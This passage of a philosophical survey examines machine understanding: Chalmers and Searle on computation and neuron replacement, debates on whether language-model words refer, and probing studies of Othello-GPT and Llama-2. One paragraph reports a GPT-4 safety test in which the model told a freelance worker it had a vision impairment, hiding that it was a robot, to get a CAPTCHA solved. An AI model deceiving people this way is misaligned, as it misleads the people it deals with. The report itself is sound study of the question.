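A more serious worry is about transitions that never happen. Suppose that while the machine is cycling through the other three rows, an engineer removes the part that would keep both lamps off. Nothing visible changes, but by Chalmers's definition the machine has stopped running the program. In 1989 Tim Maudlin used a more elaborate machine to ask how disabling an idle part could take away an experience. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited time every open system goes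 through the same sequence of states as a program on a particular run, though he doesn't defend Putnam's full conclusion. If such a sequence is enough for experience, the rock is again a candidate for having experiences.

The objection has more force against a theory of experience than against a theory of understanding. It seems strange that whether a headache occurs at three o'clock should depend on what an idle part would have done. But understanding is partly an ability. Someone who understands the story of the burned hamburger would have given a different answer if the man had eaten it and left a tip, whereas a recording of her voice would not. Chalmers likewise says that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence as he did without being a thinker.

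Shagrir argues that, on Chalmers's account, one physical object could run several complex automata at once, and so have several minds if running the right automaton is enough for a mind. Chalmers accepts this for a powerful enough computer, and it leads him to a version of the virtual mind reply to the Chinese room.

### Is a mind like a cake?

The recipe parody left open whether understanding, like a cake, needs particular ingredients. To settle this, Chalmers asks what would happen if we changed a system's materials but kept the pattern of cause and effect among its parts.

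Many things wouldn't survive having their parts replaced, even if the causal pattern among the parts stayed the same. If metal parts gradually replaced a stomach, digestion would stop at some point, because nothing would be breaking down food. A tube of toothpaste refilled with peanut butter is no longer a tube of toothpaste. Chalmers thinks minds would survive. Like functionalists, he defines a belief by its causal role, so anything that keeps the pattern keeps the belief. He makes an exception for whatever depends on the surroundings. For example, a woman who knows that it is raining no longer knows it if the rain stops, even if her brain stays the same.

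The argument depends on this account of belief, which Searle would reject. For conscious experience, Chalmers argues from what would happen if surgeons replaced a brain piece by piece, rather than from a definition.

### One neuron at a time

Zenon Pylyshyn had used the same idea against Searle in 1980. He imagined gradually replacing a person's neurons with chips that each produced the same output as the original. To make Searle's view sound ridiculous, he wrote that it implied the person would keep talking as before but "would eventually stop meaning anything by it".

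The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment in which Searle operates a patient's artificial neurons. Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one by one, and surgeons replace each of them with an artificial neuron that works by radio. When a signal reaches one, a light goes on in the Chinese room, where Searle looks up what to do and moves a switch that makes the neuron respond. Nobody who talks to Otto notices any change. If he stops understanding English at some point, it is hard to say when, or why replacing that particular neuron would end his understanding.

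Searle could say that understanding fades gradually, so no single neuron need be decisive. In 1992 he described several possible outcomes of such an operation. The patient's mind might carry on as before. Or she might go blind, try to cry out that she can't see, and hear her own voice calmly say that she sees a red object in front of her. Or her mind might stay intact while her body stopped responding, so that her doctors took her for dead. He thought only experiments could show which would happen.

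The case of the calm voice is the important one, but it is hard to make sense of. The patient's remaining neurons receive the same signals they would have received before the operation, so they do exactly what they did when she could see. Yet she is supposed to be horrified, which means something would have changed her thoughts without changing what any surviving neuron does.

Chalmers turns this into an argument by contradiction:

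1. Suppose that two systems with the same causal organisation, one made of neurons and one of chips, have different experiences.
2. Replace the neurons in small steps. Somewhere along the way there must be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences.
3. Install the chips that make the difference beside the neurons they would replace, with a switch between the two.
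4. Flipping the switch changes the person's experience, perhaps from red to blue.
5. The causal pattern stays the same, so she can't react to the change, remember it or mention it, however often someone flips the switch.

Chalmers finds the last step absurd and concludes that the first step was wrong. But people can be mistaken about their own experience. Some patients with damage to the visual parts of the brain are blind but insist that they can see. Their judgement is also impaired, which explains the mistake, whereas the woman with the switch is reasoning normally. The argument makes Searle's position harder to defend but doesn't refute it, because he can insist that a system might judge that nothing has changed when something has.

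Chalmers gets from chips to a program by replacing each neuron with a small demon that does the same job. One demon then takes over the work of two, and this repeats until a single demon updates a huge number of paper slips. This setup is roughly the Chinese room, and Chalmers thinks the mind survives at every stage.

All this concerns a detailed copy of a human brain. Someone could accept every step and still doubt that a language model understands anything, because nobody built it by copying the causal organisation of a person's brain. Otto also learned the word "hamburger" by eating hamburgers, and his chips take over connections he already had. A system without that history would have to get those connections in some other way.

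### Why Searle turned to consciousness

Searle tied understanding to experience because people always think of a thing in some particular way. A man who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, although he would reach for the same glass either way. In 1992 Searle argued that no facts about neurons or behaviour, described from outside, determine which of the two he wants. If the thought is conscious, the way it seems to him determines it. Searle concluded that an unconscious state can be *about* something only if it could become conscious, as a sleeper's belief that Paris is in France could.

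The example is weaker than it seems. If a friend offers the man a glass of H₂O, he will ask what that is. Wanting water and wanting H₂O differ in what they lead him to say and infer, so a theory based on the roles of his thoughts can distinguish them.

Terry Horgan holds that original intentionality requires conscious experience, a view philosophers call *phenomenal intentionality*. In its favour, hearing a language one knows feels very different from hearing one that sounds like noise, and Searle found the experience of understanding missing when he imagined himself in the room.

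The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a person's experience doesn't match what she seems to understand. Someone asks a woman for the sum of 5 and 7, and she answers 12, but she experiences hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If her answers are always right, it seems perverse to say that she misunderstood. A real example is Daniel Tammet, who can recite thousands of digits of pi and says that he sees colours that reveal the next digit. The encyclopedia suggests that an unconscious process probably produces both the digit and the colour. The feeling of understanding could likewise accompany a right answer without producing it.

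### Would anyone notice?

If understanding requires experience, there could in principle be a person who talks, jokes and teaches English for forty years without understanding a word. Philosophers call a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experience a *zombie*. Neither the zombie's pupils nor any examination could detect the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a distinction that makes no difference. It imagines a robot that agrees it understands nothing, because an American philosopher proved this long ago, and then returns to discussing unreliable narrators in Brontë.

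Something can be real even if people can't detect it by talking. Searle also had no reason to worry that his colleagues were zombies, since he thought that brains like his cause experience, and he could see that his colleagues had such brains. But a machine might share the behaviour without the biology. To judge whether it had experience, Searle would need to know which features of the brain produce experience, and he never claimed to know.

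If a robot discusses Brontë well, notices when it has misread a passage and copes with a novel that nobody has written about, it has most of what people want from a reader. Searle's critics may be reasonable to call this "understanding", but doing so doesn't answer him, because it replaces his question with one that observers can answer.

### The return of biology

Searle's *biological naturalism* is the view that minds depend on causal powers of the brain that a program doesn't reproduce. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has since tried to say what those powers might be. His article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that published Searle's original paper.

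Seth argues that a brain doesn't divide neatly into a program and the hardware that runs it, because what a neuron does changes its structure and depends on its chemistry. In his view, a brain's most basic job is to keep a body alive by predicting and controlling things like its heartbeat and temperature, and emotions are how this regulation feels. The regulation extends down to the metabolism of single cells, so he thinks experience may depend on being alive. Enactivists reach a similar conclusion about meaning.

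This challenges the first step of the story about Otto. Neurons also respond to hormones, blood flow and their own waste products, so a chip that did *everything* a neuron does might need a metabolism, and could hardly be called a chip. Chalmers can fairly answer that a replacement has to copy only the effects that matter for thinking, but nobody knows which effects those are.

Seth doesn't claim to have proved his case, and he thinks machine consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like living things. A functionalist could accept his account of the brain and add that regulation is itself a pattern of causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some research on anaesthesia suggests that people lose consciousness when drugs disrupt the flow of information in the cortex, which seems to favour the functionalist. But this flow might support consciousness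 only in living tissue.

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has revived Searle's argument about syntax. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) he argues that physical processes are continuous, and that they count as computation only once someone has divided them into a finite set of symbols. Whoever does this must already have experiences, he argues, so computation can't produce experience. He concludes that a program can simulate consciousness but never instantiate it. Unlike Seth, he doesn't tie consciousness to life. He thinks an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical make-up, but not because of its program.

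Lerchner is right that engineers choose which voltages to count as 0 and which as 1. But once they have built the chip, its circuits push stray voltages back towards one level or the other, and the next circuit responds accordingly, whether or not anyone is watching, so the division into two states is a fact about how the chip behaves. He may still be right that the chip's own workings don't settle what those states stand for.

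The philosopher Tom McClelland thinks neither side has the evidence it needs. In *Agnosticism about Artificial Consciousness* (2025), he points out that what scientists know about consciousness comes from studying conscious organisms. They might find that people are conscious of something whenever information about it spreads widely through the brain. But in people, the spreading always happens in living tissue, so the finding couldn't show whether a machine that spread information the same way would be conscious. Replacing someone's neurons with artificial parts would remove the biology and keep the spreading, but the patient would report the same experiences whichever side was right.

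This is a good reason not to be confident about whether machines have experiences. It calls for the same caution about whether they understand only if Horgan is right that aboutness requires experience. If a word can be about hamburgers because of its history, its causes or its use, we can ask whether a machine's words are about anything without first finding out whether the machine feels.

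## Whether the words of language models mean anything, 2020–2026

By 2020 language models could write fluent paragraphs, and some researchers had begun to describe them as understanding what they read. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, objected that a system trained only on text has no way to learn what the text means, however much of it there is. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

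They call the observable side of language *form*, which includes ink marks, sounds and bytes. Meaning, as they define it, is a relation between forms and what people use them to get across:

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents. For example, $M$ pairs "Open the window!" with the intent of getting a certain person to open a certain window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Listeners do this partly through a second relation, $C \subseteq E \times S$, which pairs each expression with its standing meaning, the part that stays the same from one use to the next. Standing meaning often isn't enough. If a photographer asks a woman to "do a Napoleon", she has to guess that he wants her to put a hand inside her coat.

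### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus manages small talk, since almost any coherent reply will do. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks B for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what rope or coconuts are, but it may have noticed that B used to say "Cool idea, great job!" after similar messages. A may be happy with that reply, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus can't help her. GPT-2, an OpenAI model of the time, generated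 "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

The argument behind the story runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only expressions.
3. Nothing can learn such a relation from the expressions alone.
4. Therefore a language model doesn't learn meaning.

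To support the third premise, they point out that children don't learn a language by overhearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't pick up German, and toddlers learn words best when an adult is attending to the same thing. This is good evidence about children, but a language model trains on far more words than any child hears, and it might learn differently.

Searle assumed that the man in the room could give perfect answers, but Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, interprets the argument as covering GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 as well as GPT-2.

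The prediction has turned out badly for the two requests in the story. Current chatbots readily give steps for building a catapult from rope and branches, and relevant advice for someone facing a bear. The octopus overheard only two people, whereas a chatbot has trained on thousands of pages about bears, but Bender and Koller wrote that the amount of text didn't matter. They thought that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This overlooks that it might instead learn something more like a rule for addition, which gives answers that nobody has listed.

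The weaker claim that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects survives. But *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes that on this definition of meaning, a system that deals only with forms fails to understand *by definition*. If so, it doesn't matter what the octopus says about the bear. Bender and Koller seem to have wanted their conclusion to be testable but also to hold whatever the tests showed. They wrote that if models trained without any paired translations came to translate as well as other models, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but added that it might only show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

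The second premise is also open to doubt. In another of Bender and Koller's examples, a model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub and then has to work out what a new program would do. They thought this impossible, because the code doesn't include the results of running it. Colleagues pointed out that much of the code includes tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a model able to interpret these tests would have some access to meaning. Ordinary text contains similar evidence about the world, such as recipes that describe what happens if the oven is too hot.

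Researchers disagreed about the argument from the start. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 survey in which specialists in language processing split about evenly on whether text alone could be enough for understanding.

### A word's place among other words

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the first premise. They argue that Bender and Koller wrongly assume reference is the key to meaning, since "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful without any object to point at. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend much on what stamps look like. A country could have stamps made of glass, or bigger than a house for very large parcels, and people would recognise them as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to things for delivery. Their view is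 a version of conceptual role semantics.

They also doubt the third premise. People's concepts shape what they write, so text contains clues to those concepts, much as the moon's movements contain clues to gravity. One of their comparisons is with AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, yet it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around where a zinc ion would sit. Whether language models recover concepts from text in a similar way is an empirical question, which researchers have tried to answer by looking inside the models.

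On this account, the octopus is like someone who doesn't know that water is H₂O. It lacks some parts of the concept of a coconut, including what coconuts look like, but has others.

This is persuasive for stamps, but proper names are harder. Suppose a chatbot outputs the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Giuseppe Peano was an Italian mathematician known for his axioms of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms of this general kind leaves some truths of arithmetic unprovable. If the chatbot's training text contained a lot about Peano, then "Peano" has a rich role, with links to "Turin" and "axioms". But if the text contained only the false sentence, the word's role fits Gödel much better. We would still say that the chatbot had made a false claim about Peano, not a true claim about Gödel under another name.

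Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a word's role, which matters for some words but not others. Reference clearly matters for "Peano", and the name's connections with other words don't seem to supply it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* argues that even a theory of meaning based on inference needs some interaction with the world, to link "this is a cat" with seeing a cat and with what people do next.

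Some philosophers hope to explain reference by a match between the structure of a model's internal states and the structure of the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) says the idea is attractive because it seems to answer the octopus argument. But the computer that could be playing chess or simulating a war matched both in structure, so a match alone doesn't determine what a state is about.

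### Words with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use the same false sentence about Peano to defend a different answer. They imagine a student who first learns of Peano by reading the sentence. When he repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though everything he believes about the man is true of Gödel. If ants traced the same sentence in the sand, they would say nothing about anyone.

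Luke has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, so neither experience nor knowledge explains the difference between him and the ants. Mandelkern and Linzen think the difference is that Luke got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. They apply this to the second premise of the octopus argument. Each "Peano" in a model's training data comes from someone who was writing about Peano, so the data doesn't consist of bare forms, and that history may be enough for the model's own "Peano" to refer to him.

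Their argument uses Putnam's externalism against his own conclusion that a conversing computer isn't talking about apples because it would converse in the same way if there were none. Luke's messages also continue without Peano, who died in 1932, yet they still refer to him.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses them, and they leave that question open. Belonging may require an intention to use a name as other people do, but they think this intention would have to be very undemanding, since small children use names successfully without thinking about reference.

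They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with a screen of text as his only contact with the world. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would say that he has managed to refer to Peano. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and his wants and intentions may be what persuades us. The example shows that isolation doesn't prevent reference, which is enough to defeat the octopus argument but not to show that something without wants could refer.

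### Reference without intentions

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had gone further in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They think philosophers have built theories of reference around human beings and should remove whatever is peculiar to humans from those theories before applying them to machines. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) describes their view as follows: a system can denote an object if that object is the main causal source of a body of information the system received in training, and no intention is necessary. On this view, if most of what a model has stored under "Peano" traces back to Peano's life and work, the name refers to him, even if some of that information is false.

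This works for a model with a normal amount of text about Peano. Its implications for Luke are less clear, since the only information he has under the name "Peano" arguably traces back to what *Gödel* did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise another difficulty about the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share. If a famous boxer is the main source of the model's information under that name, then a message telling some other Muhammad his credit score would be about the boxer. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the reference depends on where the name in this particular message came from, which is the customer's file. That seems right, but it replaces a single source for each name with a separate one for each use.

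Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is about pesticides because Carson wrote the original, even though the photocopier intends nothing. Similarly, the name "Peano" in a model's output could get its reference from the people who wrote the training text, even if the model belongs to no community. A model also writes new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that these can still inherit their meaning. They find new names harder to explain, because if a chatbot names something that nobody has named before, the name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference.

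Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a photocopier preserves what the writer meant, whereas a model preserves only patterns in the text. They imagine a community that writes exactly the sentences English speakers write but means something very different by them. A model trained on that community's text would end up with the same weights as one trained on English speakers' text, so they conclude that what the words mean has no effect on the model.

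An externalist can accept that the weights would be the same, because Oscar's head is the same as his double's and their words still refer to different liquids. It is also difficult to imagine the other community in any detail. If "Peano" had been the name of a river, people would hardly have written that Peano taught in Turin and published a set of axioms. The patterns in the text are largely due to what people were writing about.

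### A function acquired in training

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that people who debate whether language models are "grounded" often have different things in mind. They distinguish five:

- *Referential* grounding connects a representation with the thing it is about.
- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects a word with seeing, touching and moving.
- *Relational* grounding connects a word with other words.
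- *Communicative* grounding is what two speakers establish between them so that each knows what the other means.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects a system's claims with a reliable store of facts.

A chatbot that looks things up in an encyclopedia has some epistemic grounding, and a robot arm has some sensorimotor grounding, but neither kind of grounding guarantees that any of the system's states is *about* Peano. Mollo and Millière think only referential grounding bears on that question.

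Their answer draws on the teleosemantic theories of Dretske and Millikan. An internal state is about Peano if it carries information about him and training kept it for that reason. Text can carry such information, since what people write about Peano depends partly on what he did.

It is harder to say what training kept the state *for*. The first stage of training makes a model better at predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true. If most of the text credited Peano with Gödel's proof, training would favour a state that led to the same mistake. So the state's function may be to track what people write about Peano rather than Peano himself. The frog's signal raised the same problem. Mollo and Millière therefore give special weight to later training in which human raters mark down false answers, because it favours a state that produces truths about Peano over one that merely produces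 what people tend to write.

Jumbly Grindrod, in *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024), thinks it is a mistake to look for a mental state first. Millikan's theory also covers words. People keep copying the name "Peano" because it helps speakers and hearers exchange information about Peano, so the name has its own function, as a beaver's tail slap does. A chatbot's "Peano" is another copy, and Grindrod argues that it can be meaningful because it belongs to an existing language, even if the model contains no thought about Peano.

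This is plausible, but it makes it very easy for a word to have meaning. A parrot that has picked up "Peano" from a logician has also copied the word. Grindrod could accept that the parrot's "Peano" is a use of the name in some thin sense, as a recording of the logician would be. But then we learn little about a parrot or a chatbot from the fact that its word refers.

### The case for meaninglessness

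Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's words mean even this much. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if certain intentions and other attitudes lie behind it.
2. Language models don't have attitudes of the right kind.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to mean that. What she said still seems false, and only what she had in mind could have made it false. Their other example is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. They think that if no one intended one reading over the others, there is no fact about what the sentence says.

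They extend this to all words. The sound "boot" could have meant anything. It can mean part of a car in Britain but means only footwear in Canada, so a speaker's intention has to settle which convention she is following. This intention needn't be conscious. Sita has it if the thought she wants to express explains why she says what she says.

These examples show that intentions often matter, but not that the intentions must belong to whatever produces the words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe a case in which Sita overhears the sentence about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. They say that her words mean what his did. They consider such cases rare, but names usually work this way, since nearly everyone who uses "Peano" got the name from somebody else.

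They answer that borrowing a name also takes an intention. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, wrote that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would no longer be referring to the emperor. This example shows that a *new* intention can break the link with the emperor, but not that keeping the link requires an intention each time the name is used. A departure board can display that the 10:42 to Leeds is late even though nobody intended to say so this morning. That message could be traced to the intentions of whoever set up the board, but a chatbot's developers also intend its output to be in ordinary English, so the first premise supports the conclusion less than it seems to.

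Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for the second premise. One is that a model represents "bat" by the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or a piece of equipment. This reason fails because it is true only of the vector a model starts with, before attention changes it. Another is that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers shows that they stand for language, but nothing in a neuron's impulses shows what they stand for either.

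They also argue that any intentions models have are about tokens, since models are trained only to predict them. But what a process selects for can differ from what it produces. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, yet most of those animals want food and warmth and don't think about descendants.

A better reason is that software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get contradictory answers. If a chatbot credits the proof to Peano in one run and to Gödel in the next, it is hard to see how a belief about either man could explain the output. This counts against attributing a belief where the answers vary, but has less force where a model gives the same answer however someone phrases the question.

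There is also some evidence that language models have intentions. Piantadosi and Hill distinguish two things people mean by intention: that the words come from an inner representation of what they mean, and that the speaker produces them to achieve something. They think models probably have both in a limited form. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a safety test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve one of the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether he was dealing with a robot. Testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it generated text about hiding that it was a robot and making up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

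This looks like an intention to deceive, though the testers supplied the goal, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused its answer. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, an implicit intention is an inner representation that explains what a speaker says. The way models are trained doesn't settle whether they have such intentions, so we have to examine the models to find out.

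Anyone who thinks the outputs are meaningless has to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give the outputs *ersatz* meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and gets an answer about bats, she takes "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and true. This explains her behaviour well enough, but it also implies that the sentence about Peano isn't strictly false, only false on the reading people naturally give it.

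Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also argues that the reader supplies the meaning, but for a different reason. He holds that to make a claim is to take a position among people who can challenge it and hold the speaker responsible for it. In a conversation with a chatbot, only the humans occupy such positions, so the chatbot's "Peano" counts as a claim about Peano only once a person takes it up as one. He says this would be true however capable the model became. His view resembles Winograd and Flores's account of promises and has the same difficulty, which is that someone can say something without being responsible for it. A toddler who calls a horse a cow has said something false, although nobody holds her to it.

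### The word, the speaker and the thinker

Some of these writers disagree less than they appear to, because a word can refer to one person while its speaker refers to another. In an example of Kripke's, two people see a man raking leaves in the distance and take him for Jones, when he is really Smith. If one of them says "Jones is raking the leaves", the word "Jones" refers to Jones, but there is a sense in which the speaker was referring to Smith. Mandelkern and Linzen say explicitly that they are asking only about the word. The positions come apart when we ask the same questions about the chatbot's "Peano":

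| | Does the word refer to Peano? | Does the model refer to him? | Does the model understand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Only as readers take it | No | No, if it learned only from text |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Perhaps, if its role in the model fits him | Perhaps, for the same reason | To some extent |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes, if the model belongs to the community | Left open | Not needed for reference |
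| Cappelen and Dever | Yes, if he is the main source of the information | Yes, on the same condition | Not needed for reference |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Yes, through the people who wrote the text | Not needed for the word to refer | Not needed for reference |
| Mollo and Millière | Yes, if it comes from a state with the right function | Yes, through that state | A further question |
| Grindrod | Yes, as part of a public language | Not needed for the word to refer | Not needed for reference |
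| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No | No | No |
| Fenoglio | Only once people take it up | No | A secondary question |

There is a good case that the *word* refers. This is the simplest explanation of why the sentence about Peano is false, and the main argument against it depends on the producer having an intention that borrowed names don't obviously need. But this is a modest result, since words on a photocopy refer too. To say that the *model* refers, we need it to have either something whose function is to track Peano or an intention to talk about him. Mollo and Millière give the clearest account of what that would be.

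Understanding requires more than reference. Luke refers to Peano but understands almost nothing about him, and he wouldn't notice if the next page were about a different Peano. Someone who understood the subject would doubt the sentence because they would see that Gödel's proof applies to Peano's axioms. Chatbots often generate explanations of this kind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports Cappelen and Dever's argument that the impression of talking to someone soon wears off with ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, but persists with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that a more convincing performance may only make people's mistake harder to notice. Their second point is fair, but it applies to the *impression* of understanding, not to tests of whether a model can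 spot the error about Peano in an unfamiliar proof.

### Pictures and feedback

Bender and Koller didn't apply their argument to models that train on images as well as text. They accepted that a system can learn meaning to the extent that its data represents what people are trying to communicate. Photographs alone wouldn't be enough, because the system also needs something that connects them to words, such as captions. So their argument no longer applies to many of the chatbots people use, though it still matters for what a system can learn from text alone.

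Piantadosi and Hill think pictures enrich the meanings a model already has, much as chemistry enriched the concept of water. Harnad would count pictures as a start on grounding "coconut", since a model trained on captioned photographs can pick out a coconut. Mollo and Millière think images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A camera gives a model more vectors, and something still has to make those vectors about coconuts. On any of these theories, pictures matter very little for "Peano". A portrait would help a model recognise him, but Luke referred to him without having seen one.

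Feedback about truth changes more, at least for anyone who thinks function matters, because it gives a model's states a standard they can fail to meet. How much it changes depends on where the feedback comes from. Human raters reward what they *believe* is true, and a rater who had never heard of Gödel might approve the sentence about Peano. Developers now also train models to write programs by running the code and rewarding whatever passes the tests. This supplies what Bender and Koller said was missing from the Java on GitHub, so it is hard to maintain that these models have learned only the form of Java.

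A developer can check a model's claims about Peano only against encyclopedias and archives, which are more text. But historians depend on the same documents, and no one thinks this prevents them from writing about Peano. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still say that a historian, unlike a model, intends to write about him. Better feedback can't meet this objection unless it also produces something in the model that functions as an intention.

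## What has been found inside language models, 2022–2026

In Searle's story, the only things in the room that have anything to do with hamburgers are Chinese characters, which the man only matches with other characters. A language model might work roughly like this, using a vast collection of statistics about which words tend to follow which. But training might also have produced something inside it that keeps track of what the words describe. Searle thought a program would understand nothing in either case, but the difference matters to most of his critics, and researchers can investigate it by experiment.

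Researchers have much better access to a network than to a brain. Keller and Eisenmann point out that a brain scanner typically averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons in a cube of tissue three millimetres wide, whereas a researcher with a copy of a network can record exactly what every unit does. It is harder to find out how those numbers relate to things in the world, such as hamburgers.

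### How to read a state and how to change it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model keeps track of whether the door in a story is open. She runs the model on thousands of stories and, at the end of each one, saves the list of numbers that a certain layer has produced. She labels each list "open" or "shut". If $\mathbf{x}$ is one of these lists, she then looks for weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ that make

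$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

positive when the door is open and negative when it is shut. This formula is a *linear probe*. If it also gives the right answers for stories she hasn't used before, the layer carries information about the door.

A more complicated probe may compute much of the answer itself. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes the extreme case, in which a probe is powerful enough to recover the model's input and compute the answer from scratch. Researchers therefore often train the same probe on a network with random weights to see how much worse it does. Even a simple and accurate probe may find information that the model never uses, just as a tree's rings carry information about its age that the tree doesn't use.

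An *intervention* tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher stops the calculation partway and moves the state in the direction that the probe associates with an open door,

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{w},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far it moves. The later layers then carry on from $\mathbf{x}'$. If the story left the door shut, but the model now continues it with somebody walking straight through, that is good evidence that the later layers were using the state.

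### Othello from lists of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players put black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To tell which moves are legal, a player has to know what is on the squares, which depends on the whole game so far.

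Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four central ones, which are filled at the start. The input included no picture of the board, no statement of the rules, and nothing to show which squares were next to each other.

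After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. It hadn't simply memorised the games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong, only a little better than on a network with random weights. A probe that was a tiny neural network got only 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about a quarter on random weights.

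The researchers changed the model's internal state until the probe indicated a different colour for one disc. They then compared the model's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves omitted. The new predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions measured against the same board. The method worked even for positions that no legal game could produce.

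Li and colleagues had probed for slightly the wrong categories. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. At the best layer, the probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. On this scheme a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, much as different bees could be the-bee-I-am-attacking at different times in Agre and Chapman's program. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner in the model's representation just by adding a vector, and the model's moves changed to match. A failed probe may therefore show only that the researcher chose the wrong categories.

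But the model's internal representation of the board doesn't fully explain its moves. From about halfway through a game, its predictions of legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be read. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has simpler methods for the end of the game, when few empty squares remain. Changing the internal board still changed its moves at that stage, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler methods.

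### Where is Dallas?

Othello-GPT processed only moves. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the real world in Llama-2, a family of models Meta trained on ordinary text. They entered the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Probes on the largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world, but only 0.36 for places within New York City, many of which are obscure. Probes also predicted when historical figures had died, scoring 0.84.

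Llama-2 might have represented only which country each place was in, and the probe might have learned the countries' locations from its labels. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on every country but one and tested them on the missing country. The errors more than doubled but were still well below the level expected by chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe learns to convert into ours.

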